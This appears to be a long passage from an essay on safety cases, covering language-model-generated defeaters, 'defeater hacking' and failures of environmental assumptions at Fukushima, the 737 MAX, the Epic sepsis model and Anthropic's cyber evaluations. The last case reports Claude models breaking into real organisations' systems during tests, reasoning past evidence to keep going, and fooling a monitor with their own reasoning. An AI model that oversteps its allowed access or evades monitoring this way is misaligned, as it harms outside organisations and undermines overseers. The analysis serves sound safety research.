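Language models can also suggest doubts, which is a different skill from ranking them. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two assurance cases, without any background on the systems. One case was for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beams, and the other was for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already written 123 doubts, or defeaters, for the two cases. The model fully reproduced more than half of them, partly reproduced more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

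Gohar and Lutz found that the model tended to miss doubts that question an assumption hidden inside a claim. One claim about the accelerator relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. Human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to watch, since a similar one could give a false indication that the beam was safe. The model accepted the claim's premise and looked for problems elsewhere. Unstated assumptions about the environment are easy to miss in the same way, although a newer model with more information about the system might do better.

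The model also generated five plausible doubts about the battery that the human analysts had not listed. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging something, such as birds, which do sometimes attack drones. Other doubts it generated were far-fetched, including some about budget constraints.

In *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) tested the later GPT-4 Turbo and judged it effective at identifying defeaters. She rated how reasonable its defeaters were and measured how closely their wording matched that of existing ones. Similar wording is weak evidence of quality, because "gusts above 18 metres per second" and "gusts above 81 metres per second" look almost the same but describe very different winds.

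*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a study of 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the accelerator's protection system. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay and why it mattered. About 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. The people and the model each found doubts that the other had missed.

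The practitioners' choices suggest that many of the model's doubts were useful, but the ratings of the 171 are less reassuring. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares two expert reviewers' scores. For each part of a defeater, a reviewer gave 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

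| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it applies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases (56%). Both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed about 57% of the time if they had assigned their scores at random. Kappa is often low when most scores are the same, so the negative value makes their agreement look worse than it was. Still, they disagreed on 33 of the 75 cases with only three scores to choose from.

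The experts were also answering a fairly easy question, which was how well each doubt was stated. A specific and reasonable doubt can still be false or trivial. An important one can also be badly written. For example, one defeater pointed out that the cruise control relied on radar and machine learning whose inner workings nobody had analysed. It received 2 for its reason but 0 for location, because it did not name a claim. If experts disagree this much about how well a doubt is stated, they may disagree even more about how likely it is to be true.

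Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to give the scores instead, using defeaters the reviewers agreed on. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no mistakes. The program is more consistent than two people, but it learned from the cases the reviewers found easiest to agree on and will repeat any mistakes they shared.

### When doubts are cheap and answers are expensive

A language model can write a hundred doubts in the time a person takes to write one. Viger argues that the danger is small because a model's mistakes create false doubt rather than false confidence, making people too cautious instead of unsafe. This is convincing when an engineer can dismiss a false doubt by checking a document, but less so when refuting a false doubt about fog takes 30,000 trips, because the money for those trips could have gone to investigating a real problem.

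Suppose people list 100 doubts, of which 10 are true and serious. A quick screening keeps 80% of the serious doubts and 10% of the rest, which leaves 8 serious doubts and 9 harmless ones to investigate. A model then adds 900 more doubts, of which another 10 are serious. The same screening keeps 8 of these and 89 harmless ones. The team needs 97 more investigations to find 8 more serious problems. That is about 12 investigations per problem, compared with about 2 for the original list.

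| Source of doubts | Doubts listed | Serious doubts kept | Harmless doubts kept | Investigations per serious doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Language model | 900 | 8 | 89 | 12 |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. To keep the second batch down to 17 investigations, the screening would have to let through only 1% of the harmless doubts instead of 10%. Triage is therefore harder when doubts are easy to generate. It is also more valuable, because the model in this example found eight serious problems that people had missed.

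The team can reduce the work by grouping doubts that one measurement would settle, or by choosing a limit that makes a whole group of doubts irrelevant. A model could also search weather records and old accident reports for answers. But if nobody has measured the wind on the route, someone still has to measure it.

Rohlinger and colleagues cite a further objection from Graydon, who found that work on generating defeaters often redefines them as hazards or ways of failing instead of flaws in an argument. He suggests that a generic search for defeaters may not replace proper safety analysis. That warning is fair, but the redefinition matters less for doubts about the environment, because the team needs to know about any hazard it hasn't listed.

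### The people who write the case have a stake in it

The estimates discussed so far have been honest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that people who write a safety case for their own system are prone to motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards the conclusion they want. For example, developers who hope to show that a model lacks dangerous skills may test it on tasks unlikely to reveal them.

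The same thing can happen when they rank doubts, and the ranking can favour the company even if nobody lies. If confirming a doubt would delay the launch, the team may be tempted to call it far-fetched. If investigating it would take a lot of work, they have a respectable reason to leave it until later. Doubts about the environment are especially easy to dismiss or postpone, because they often take a lot of work to investigate and there is little evidence of how probable they are.

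Leveson, who developed the idea of monitoring safety assumptions, has criticised safety cases on similar grounds. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so engineers should try to show how it could be unsafe. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is a well-known example of the attitude she criticises. Khakzad Shahandashti quotes the finding that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

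One reply is that defeaters make the search for danger part of the safety case. This can work, as it did for the company that found 25 unnoticed problems. But if the same people write both the case and the defeaters, they also decide which dangers to look for.

Another reply is that the problem comes from writing the case too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. Its authors want developers to start the case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They criticise much of the work on frontier AI for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. Starting early should help with assumptions about the environment. A team that begins to doubt its wind forecasts while it is still designing the drone can choose stronger motors,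 but a month before launch it has a strong incentive to rank that doubt low.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt's objection that safety cases for frontier AI are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. A good team would use one that way, but the practice of older industries is only partial evidence of whether a company in a hurry would.

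### Choosing doubts that flatter the case

Gohar and colleagues call the deliberate version of the problem "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters so that a case looks more robust than it is. They introduced Defeater Cards partly to make this harder, but accept that the risk remains.

Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal to express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. Suppose a driverless-car company has resolved nine doubts out of ten and the open one concerns fog. If it adds 90 trivial doubts and resolves them all, its score rises from 9 out of 10 to 99 out of 100, though it has learned nothing more about fog. Several practitioners noticed that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, so the company wouldn't have to invent the doubts.

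Whether a company gains by padding its safety case with trivial doubts depends on how much resolving a doubt adds to confidence in the case. Some specialists think it should only restore the confidence that the case had before anyone raised the doubt. Under that rule, trivial doubts don't increase the calculated confidence. Others think that finding and resolving a doubt should raise confidence, which is reasonable for a serious doubt but rewards padding. A long list of resolved doubts may impress an executive under either rule.

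A subtler trick is to misclassify a doubt. For example, a team can give a doubt about gusts the lowest priority by describing the necessary changes to the drone as local. Leaving a doubt out altogether is the hardest trick to detect, because a reviewer has nothing to look at.

Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and past failures, and assessment by third parties. Logs can raise many doubts about places where the system has already operated, but they contain little about a new city. A reviewer could also have a language model write a separate list of doubts and ask why any serious ones are missing from the company's list. A few far-fetched suggestions would do little harm here.

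### Bringing in outside challengers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes that the developer's team make the strongest case it can and that other people try to find flaws in it. The team first criticises its own case, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not help write it then look for more defeaters, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The paper compares this with a trial, where the opposing biases of the defence and the prosecution partly correct each other.

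But a trial also needs a judge, and it is not obvious who that should be for a safety case. An executive at the developer wants to launch the product. A regulator has less reason to favour the company but may lack the expertise. The same paper reports that British regulators at a workshop complained of having too few technical staff, and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States take government jobs. It also warns that wording can sway a decision-maker. For example, patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do.

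The two sides also know different things. An outsider without access may spend weeks on a doubt that the developer could settle with one document. But the developer may lack information about the environment. A local pilot probably knows more about wind between the buildings, and a hospital's computer staff know whether its backups work. An expert on AI models is not necessarily a good judge of either, so the challengers should include people who know the place where the system will operate.

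A developer could also let outside assessors work inside the company, which could be particularly useful for doubts about the people there. It is hard to judge from a document whether managers would follow a shutdown protocol under pressure, but someone who works alongside them can see how they treat smaller safety rules when a deadline is close. The assessors would be less able to judge how customers use a model or whether hospitals could recover from an attack.

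The terms of such access would matter too. If the agreed scope covers a model's abilities but not the company's decisions, a doubt about the managers may fall outside it. A company that helps set the scope can therefore leave out an awkward subject without rejecting any findings. A right to redact the report can protect real secrets, including details that would help attackers, but readers cannot always tell whether a missing passage was important. A right to delay publication does little harm while the model is in development, but if the model is already in use, people remain exposed during the delay.

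An assessor who can only publish has less power than a regulator who can restrict a service, because publication works by embarrassing the company or informing someone else who can act.

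## What happened when assumptions about the environment proved false

Four failures are documented in enough detail to show what people assumed, who doubted it beforehand and what they did about the doubt. They are the flooding of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the poor performance of a sepsis warning system in American hospitals, and AI cybersecurity tests that reached real companies through the internet. Nobody appears to have written a safety case for the plant, the aircraft, the sepsis model or the AI tests. The plant had a licence and a design basis, the aircraft had certification documents, and the sepsis model had its developer's accuracy figures. The AI tests relied on an understanding between two companies about how one of them had set up its computers.

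### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the plant in the 1960s, it assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the level recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The site had no tsunami records, and according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), this absence of data supported the low figure. That was weak evidence, much like citing a lack of reports to show that patients don't tamper with insulin pumps. Designers in other countries also relied on historical records at the time, but they commonly added a margin for what the records might have missed.

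In 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method that gave tsunami heights of 5.4 to 6.1 metres for the site, but it assumed that no earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench directly offshore would cause a tsunami. The same year, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion thought that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. It put the chance of one off Fukushima at 6% in 30 years, according to *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, an account by the campaign group CNIC.

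In 2008, TEPCO calculated that the Headquarters' view implied a tsunami of about 15 metres at the plant (15.7 metres according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster*, 2023). The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* calls the calculation hypothetical, because the standard method excluded the kind of earthquake it assumed and there was not yet an agreed model of its source.

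In June 2009, TEPCO asked the engineers' society to study the question. TEPCO also surveyed the coast for sediment from a great ninth-century tsunami, and found some in the north of Fukushima Prefecture but none in the south. The society's review was still under way in March 2011. By then TEPCO had raised some pump motors to suit the 6.1-metre estimate, but it had taken no interim measures against the higher estimate, and the regulator had not required any.

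There was some reason to ask for more study, because resolving the doubt required geological surveys and some agreement among seismologists, which can take years. Even a complete review might have given the wrong answer, since the earthquake that came had a magnitude of 9.0, which Japanese scientists had not considered credible off Fukushima. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's strict standard, a team would have had to address the magnitude 8.2 earthquake, because a government body had raised it, but could have left out a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in good faith.

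On 11 March 2011, the first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls held it back. Ten minutes later, a second wave of 14 to 15 metres flooded the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power, and the reactors in Units 1, 2 and 3 suffered severe damage.

Some of the loss resulted from where the equipment stood. The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, three of which were air-cooled and did not depend on the seawater pumps. The flood seems to have spared all three, but it ruined the electrical panels for two of them, which were in a basement. The third, in a separate building on higher ground, kept running and supplied Unit 6. Workers later connected it to Unit 5 as well, and neither reactor melted down.

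TEPCO could have estimated the risk of waiting. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 0.6%, or 1 in 160, for the three years between the calculation and the disaster. A court later set the damages at 13 trillion yen. If the earthquake was certain to do that much damage, the expected loss over the three years was about 80 billion yen, or 8 billion if TEPCO thought the Headquarters had only a 10% chance of being right. Effective interim protection was worth buying before the study finished if it cost less than the expected loss. The 13 trillion yen figure was only available after the disaster, but TEPCO already knew that a meltdown would be ruinous.

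Japanese courts spent years on whether the danger was foreseeable.

| Ruling | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019 | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No, they could not have foreseen the tsunami |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Must the state compensate residents for not forcing TEPCO to act? | No, because action might not have prevented the accident |
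| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Must executives pay damages to the company? | Yes, 13 trillion yen |
| Tokyo High Court, January 2023 | Should the acquittals stand? | Yes |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Should the acquittals stand? | Yes, a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Should the 13 trillion yen award stand? | No, the tsunami was not foreseeable |

World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* reports the first acquittal, and Newsday (2025) and JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* report the last two rulings. The 2025 acquittal covered two executives because the third had died. Claims Journal reports that the Supreme Court also called the disaster unforeseeable in June 2022. But the official summary in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* bases the ruling on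 causation instead, and CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* complains that the judges avoided foreseeability.

The argument about causation is more useful for engineers. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, summarises the court's reasoning that a seawall designed for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake would very probably not have stopped the flood from a much larger one. The calculated waves also came from the south, so TEPCO might have built the wall on the wrong side. Watertight rooms were another option. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the July 2022 court noted that parts of the plant, and plants elsewhere, already had them. They work the same whichever direction the wave comes from, but it is uncertain whether they would have held, since the water around Units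 1 to 4 was up to 5.5 metres deep.

The final rulings don't show that TEPCO was right to wait. A criminal court decides whether to punish somebody for failing to foresee an event. A 1 in 160 chance may be far too small to justify punishment but large enough to justify moving an electrical panel.

### Pilot reactions on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly when there was no need. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice at once, counteract the movement with the ordinary controls and follow a procedure they already knew.

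Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond within the four seconds that federal guidance assumed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes a 2012 simulator session in which one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. More general evidence came from *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), in which Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator. The pilots handled the emergencies much less consistently when they came as a surprise than when they followed the familiar training script.

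Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator that moved the tail surface as MCAS would. But the tests did not reproduce the sensor fault that would set MCAS off, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the American accident investigators. A real fault would also make the control column shake and bring up warnings about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore faced one problem, without the several simultaneous alarms that the accident crews had to handle. Flight tests without turbulence have the same kind of flaw. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) notes that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without giving clear direction on multiple alerts.

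A better test would have simulated the faulty sensor with ordinary airline crews who had not been told what to expect. If one crew in ten failed to respond in time, testing 29 crews would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so Boeing could have discovered a serious problem with its assumption in weeks of simulator time. It could hardly have proved the assumption good this way, because showing that fewer than 1 crew in 1,000 would fail takes about 3,000 crews, and even then a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

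The company classed the failure as less than catastrophic and kept the single sensor. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019).

The 19 weeks between the crashes test the monitoring view. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an analysis that December, which the House committee later made public, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had recognized the danger and begun to respond, but its interim measure relied on pilots reacting correctly, which was the assumption in doubt.

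The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes made safety depend much less on how quickly pilots react to a barrage of alarms, so engineers did not have to settle that question first. Certification of other systems on other aircraft still depends on assumptions about pilots' reactions, so the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers account for the combined effect of alerts. The NTSB noted that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so the report supports conclusions about the certification process but not about whether those crews could have recovered.

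### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic Systems sells patient-record software to hospitals, and the software included a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A hospital that switched the model on assumed that the score would work for its own patients and with its own testing and recording habits.

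Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Using a definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria, they found an AUC of 0.63.

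At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these, or 12%, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the kind of case that would justify an alert. But for each of these, staff would have had to deal with about 37 other flagged stays.

This doubt was easy to check from the hospital's existing records. By the usual formula for the error in an AUC, 100 sepsis cases are enough to measure a value near 0.63 to within about 0.06, which would have ruled out 0.76. At Michigan, 100 cases occur in about 1,500 stays, or less than two weeks of admissions. Someone still had to define sepsis carefully and extract the data, and a small hospital may have nobody who can. But the check required no new patients and put nobody at risk. Many hospitals had adopted the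 model without any published independent evaluation.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for the hospital as a customer would. This objection answers only part of the criticism, because adjusting the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms but can't change the AUC. In 2022, the company released a new version and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. In effect, this left each hospital to settle the doubt about its local conditions.

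Later studies give some support to that approach. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 even within one network. The environment could also change while a model was in use. Wong and colleagues reported in a separate paper that when Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%.

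Another doubt was whether the model could predict sepsis before doctors suspected it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders enter the record that the model uses. A validation that includes scores from after that point partly measures how well the model detects the doctor's suspicion. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the model's performance was close to guessing when they counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the illness.

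The model may still help in some places. In a randomised trial in one emergency department (Tarabichi et al., 2022), patients whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. An alert can speed up treatment even when it gives doctors little information they could not have worked out themselves. The poor AUC is therefore stronger evidence against relying on the model to find sepsis than against using it at all.

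### AI tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems. In these exercises, a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environments, built by the testing company Irregular, were connected to the internet.

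In seven runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while trying to complete the exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. Nobody at either company noticed until July, when OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models and Anthropic reviewed its records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either.

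A single attempt to reach an outside address would have shown that the connection was open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions. Graydon imagines a similar situation, in which each reviewer supposes that somebody else has confirmed a statement about the environment. The same contractor's error also exposed models from OpenAI.

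Watching what the models did was a much slower way to find the problem. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them involved a break-in, about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs has a 19% chance of containing one. Irregular adds that the runs naturally look suspicious, because models are supposed to attack things in them, and that the break-ins usually came hundreds of steps into a run. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review.

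The assumption that the fictional company names didn't belong to real organisations needed more than a connection test. Irregular normally checks the names, but it missed an obscure website with the same name as one of its targets. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, which is sensible because somebody could register a matching name after any earlier check.

The incidents also exposed doubt about whether a model would stop if its targets turned out to be real, and this doubt is very hard to settle. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

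The conclusion rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but usually carried on when the researchers replayed the run, so a single good outcome would have been misleading evidence about that model.

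Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply to real use because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Anthropic says that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and that how to build tests that predict behaviour in deployment is still an open research problem.

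Anthropic was assessing its own models, so it had a stake in the answer. The September account is less flattering than the July one, which is some reason to take it seriously. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate with wide access to records and staff.

Anthropic changed its tests before it had settled the questions about the models' behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Testers must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and run a monitor that can end the evaluation. They must also phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. If the environment is connected to the internet without anyone knowing, a claim that it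 is isolated may mislead the model as well as the testers. An instruction still applies in that case, although the model has to obey it.

Anthropic also found that one of its existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its environment shares the model's mistakes about it. Closing the network connection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on any such account.

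### Comparing the work with the available safeguards

The four cases contain at least five doubts, and the work needed to check them ranges from minutes to years.

| Doubt | Work to check it | Safeguard available without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could a tsunami far above 6.1 metres reach the plant? | Years of study, perhaps without a firm answer | Watertight rooms, electrical panels on higher ground |
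| Would pilots react in time with several alarms sounding? | Weeks in a simulator to find a common failure, thousands of crews to rule out a rare one | Comparing two sensors and limiting what MCAS could do |
| Would the sepsis score work on this hospital's patients? | Two weeks of existing records and a capable analyst | Leaving the alerts off |
| Could the tested models reach the internet? | Minutes, before each run | Blocking outside connections by default |
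| Would a model stop if its targets were real? | An open research problem | The same blocked connection |

Nobody had the job of questioning the assumptions behind the sepsis score and the network connection. Bloomfield and Rushby's strict standard would have worked well in both cases, because it would have required somebody to write down the assumption and check it before use, which would have taken very little effort relative to the consequences. Proportionate effort would have led to the same check, since a score that divides by effort ranks a check that takes minutes near the top of any list. These cases therefore don't favor either view over the other.

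Under the strict standard, the calculation of a 15-metre tsunami at Fukushima would have left the claim about flooding unsupported until somebody settled the doubt or openly accepted the risk. But the plant had been running for decades, and a rule about the decision to deploy has little force once that decision has been made. "Further study" could go on for years while the reactors ran. To change anything, the standard would have needed a deadline by which TEPCO had to shut the plant down, protect it or openly accept the risk.

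The scoring formula would have done no better in this case. It would have ranked the doubt low because the investigation was long and the earthquake improbable. A value-of-information calculation would have favoured putting cheap protection in place first and investigating the geology afterwards, because the possible loss was so large.

Restricting the conditions of use suits cases where engineers control the boundary. They can restrict a network connection, for example, far more easily than they can keep driverless cars out of construction zones. At Fukushima, nobody could limit the height of the sea to 6 metres, so the equivalent of a restriction was to shut down the reactors or protect their cooling equipment. On the 737 MAX, limits on weather or routes would not have helped the pilots, so the useful restriction was on MCAS itself.

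Monitoring worked best where harm built up gradually and records accumulated, as in the hospitals. It worked badly where responding took longer than the time until the next failure. An earthquake gave Fukushima 40 minutes' warning of the tsunami, long enough to leave the shore but not to move a generator. The Claude tests had complete logs but still ran for months, because nobody had assigned a person or a program to look for outside connections. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning comes early enough for a response to help. That criterion would have ruled out relying on monitoring for the tsunami and the aircraft.

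In all four cases, somebody could have limited the harm without settling the doubt. The best safeguards were those whose success depended least on the assumption in question. Building a seawall of the right height in the right place requires much of the knowledge that TEPCO lacked, while putting electrical panels on higher ground requires much less. A second sensor, unlike a reminder to pilots, mostly does not rely on the pilots. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Switching off MCAS when the sensors disagree leaves the pilots without it, and cutting off the internet makes some AI tests less realistic.

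### Why these cases can mislead

These four cases show that an important assumption can be wrong and that somebody may have known enough to doubt it. But people investigated these assumptions because all four failed, so we can't infer from them how often such doubts prove correct.

Suppose engineers in an industry raise 1,000 doubts, of which 20 are true, and a document as worrying as TEPCO's calculation exists for 80% of the true doubts and 20% of the false ones. An investigator who looks only at the failures finds such a document in 16 of the 20 cases, and may conclude that companies ignore clear warnings. But there are also 196 equally worrying documents about doubts that were false. When a company receives one of these documents, the chance that the doubt is true is about 1 in 13. Acting on all of them could still be right if each safeguard costs little and each failure is ruinous, but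 an investigator can't establish that from the failures alone.

| | Doubts raised | With a worrying document |
|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 16 |
| False | 980 | 196 |

Hindsight then makes the 16 look clearer than they were. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter said yes. Another group read the same facts, learned that a flood had occurred, and judged whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. More than half said it had been. People reading about Fukushima are in the second group's position. They know which of the competing estimates came close to the real wave, so the figure 15.7 stands out to them in documents where it was one of several.

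The bias does not explain everything. Judges who knew about the disaster still decided in 2025 that it had been unforeseeable, and the test pilot who took more than ten seconds did so six years before the first crash. A record made before the failure is much better evidence of what people knew than their later memories. But investigators still choose which records to quote, and the files of an aircraft that never crashed might contain a test just as alarming.

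This problem affects the sepsis study less, because Wong and colleagues counted all the hospital stays in their study period, not only those in which a patient died. Anthropic's search also had a known total, although the total was of test runs, not assumptions. Neither shows how many other models worked well in new hospitals, or how many test environments stayed sealed as intended.

There is almost no record of doubts that people were right to leave alone, or of most precautions that worked. The Tokai nuclear plant, down the coast from Fukushima, is an exception. In response to a new tsunami estimate that Ibaraki Prefecture published in 2007, the plant's operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. TEPCO found that the prefecture's estimate did not exceed its own figures for Fukushima. In 2011, the tsunami at Tokai reached about 5.4 metres. Water got through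 an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. Without the tsunami, nobody would have had a reason to study the wall, and its cost would have appeared only in the operator's accounts.
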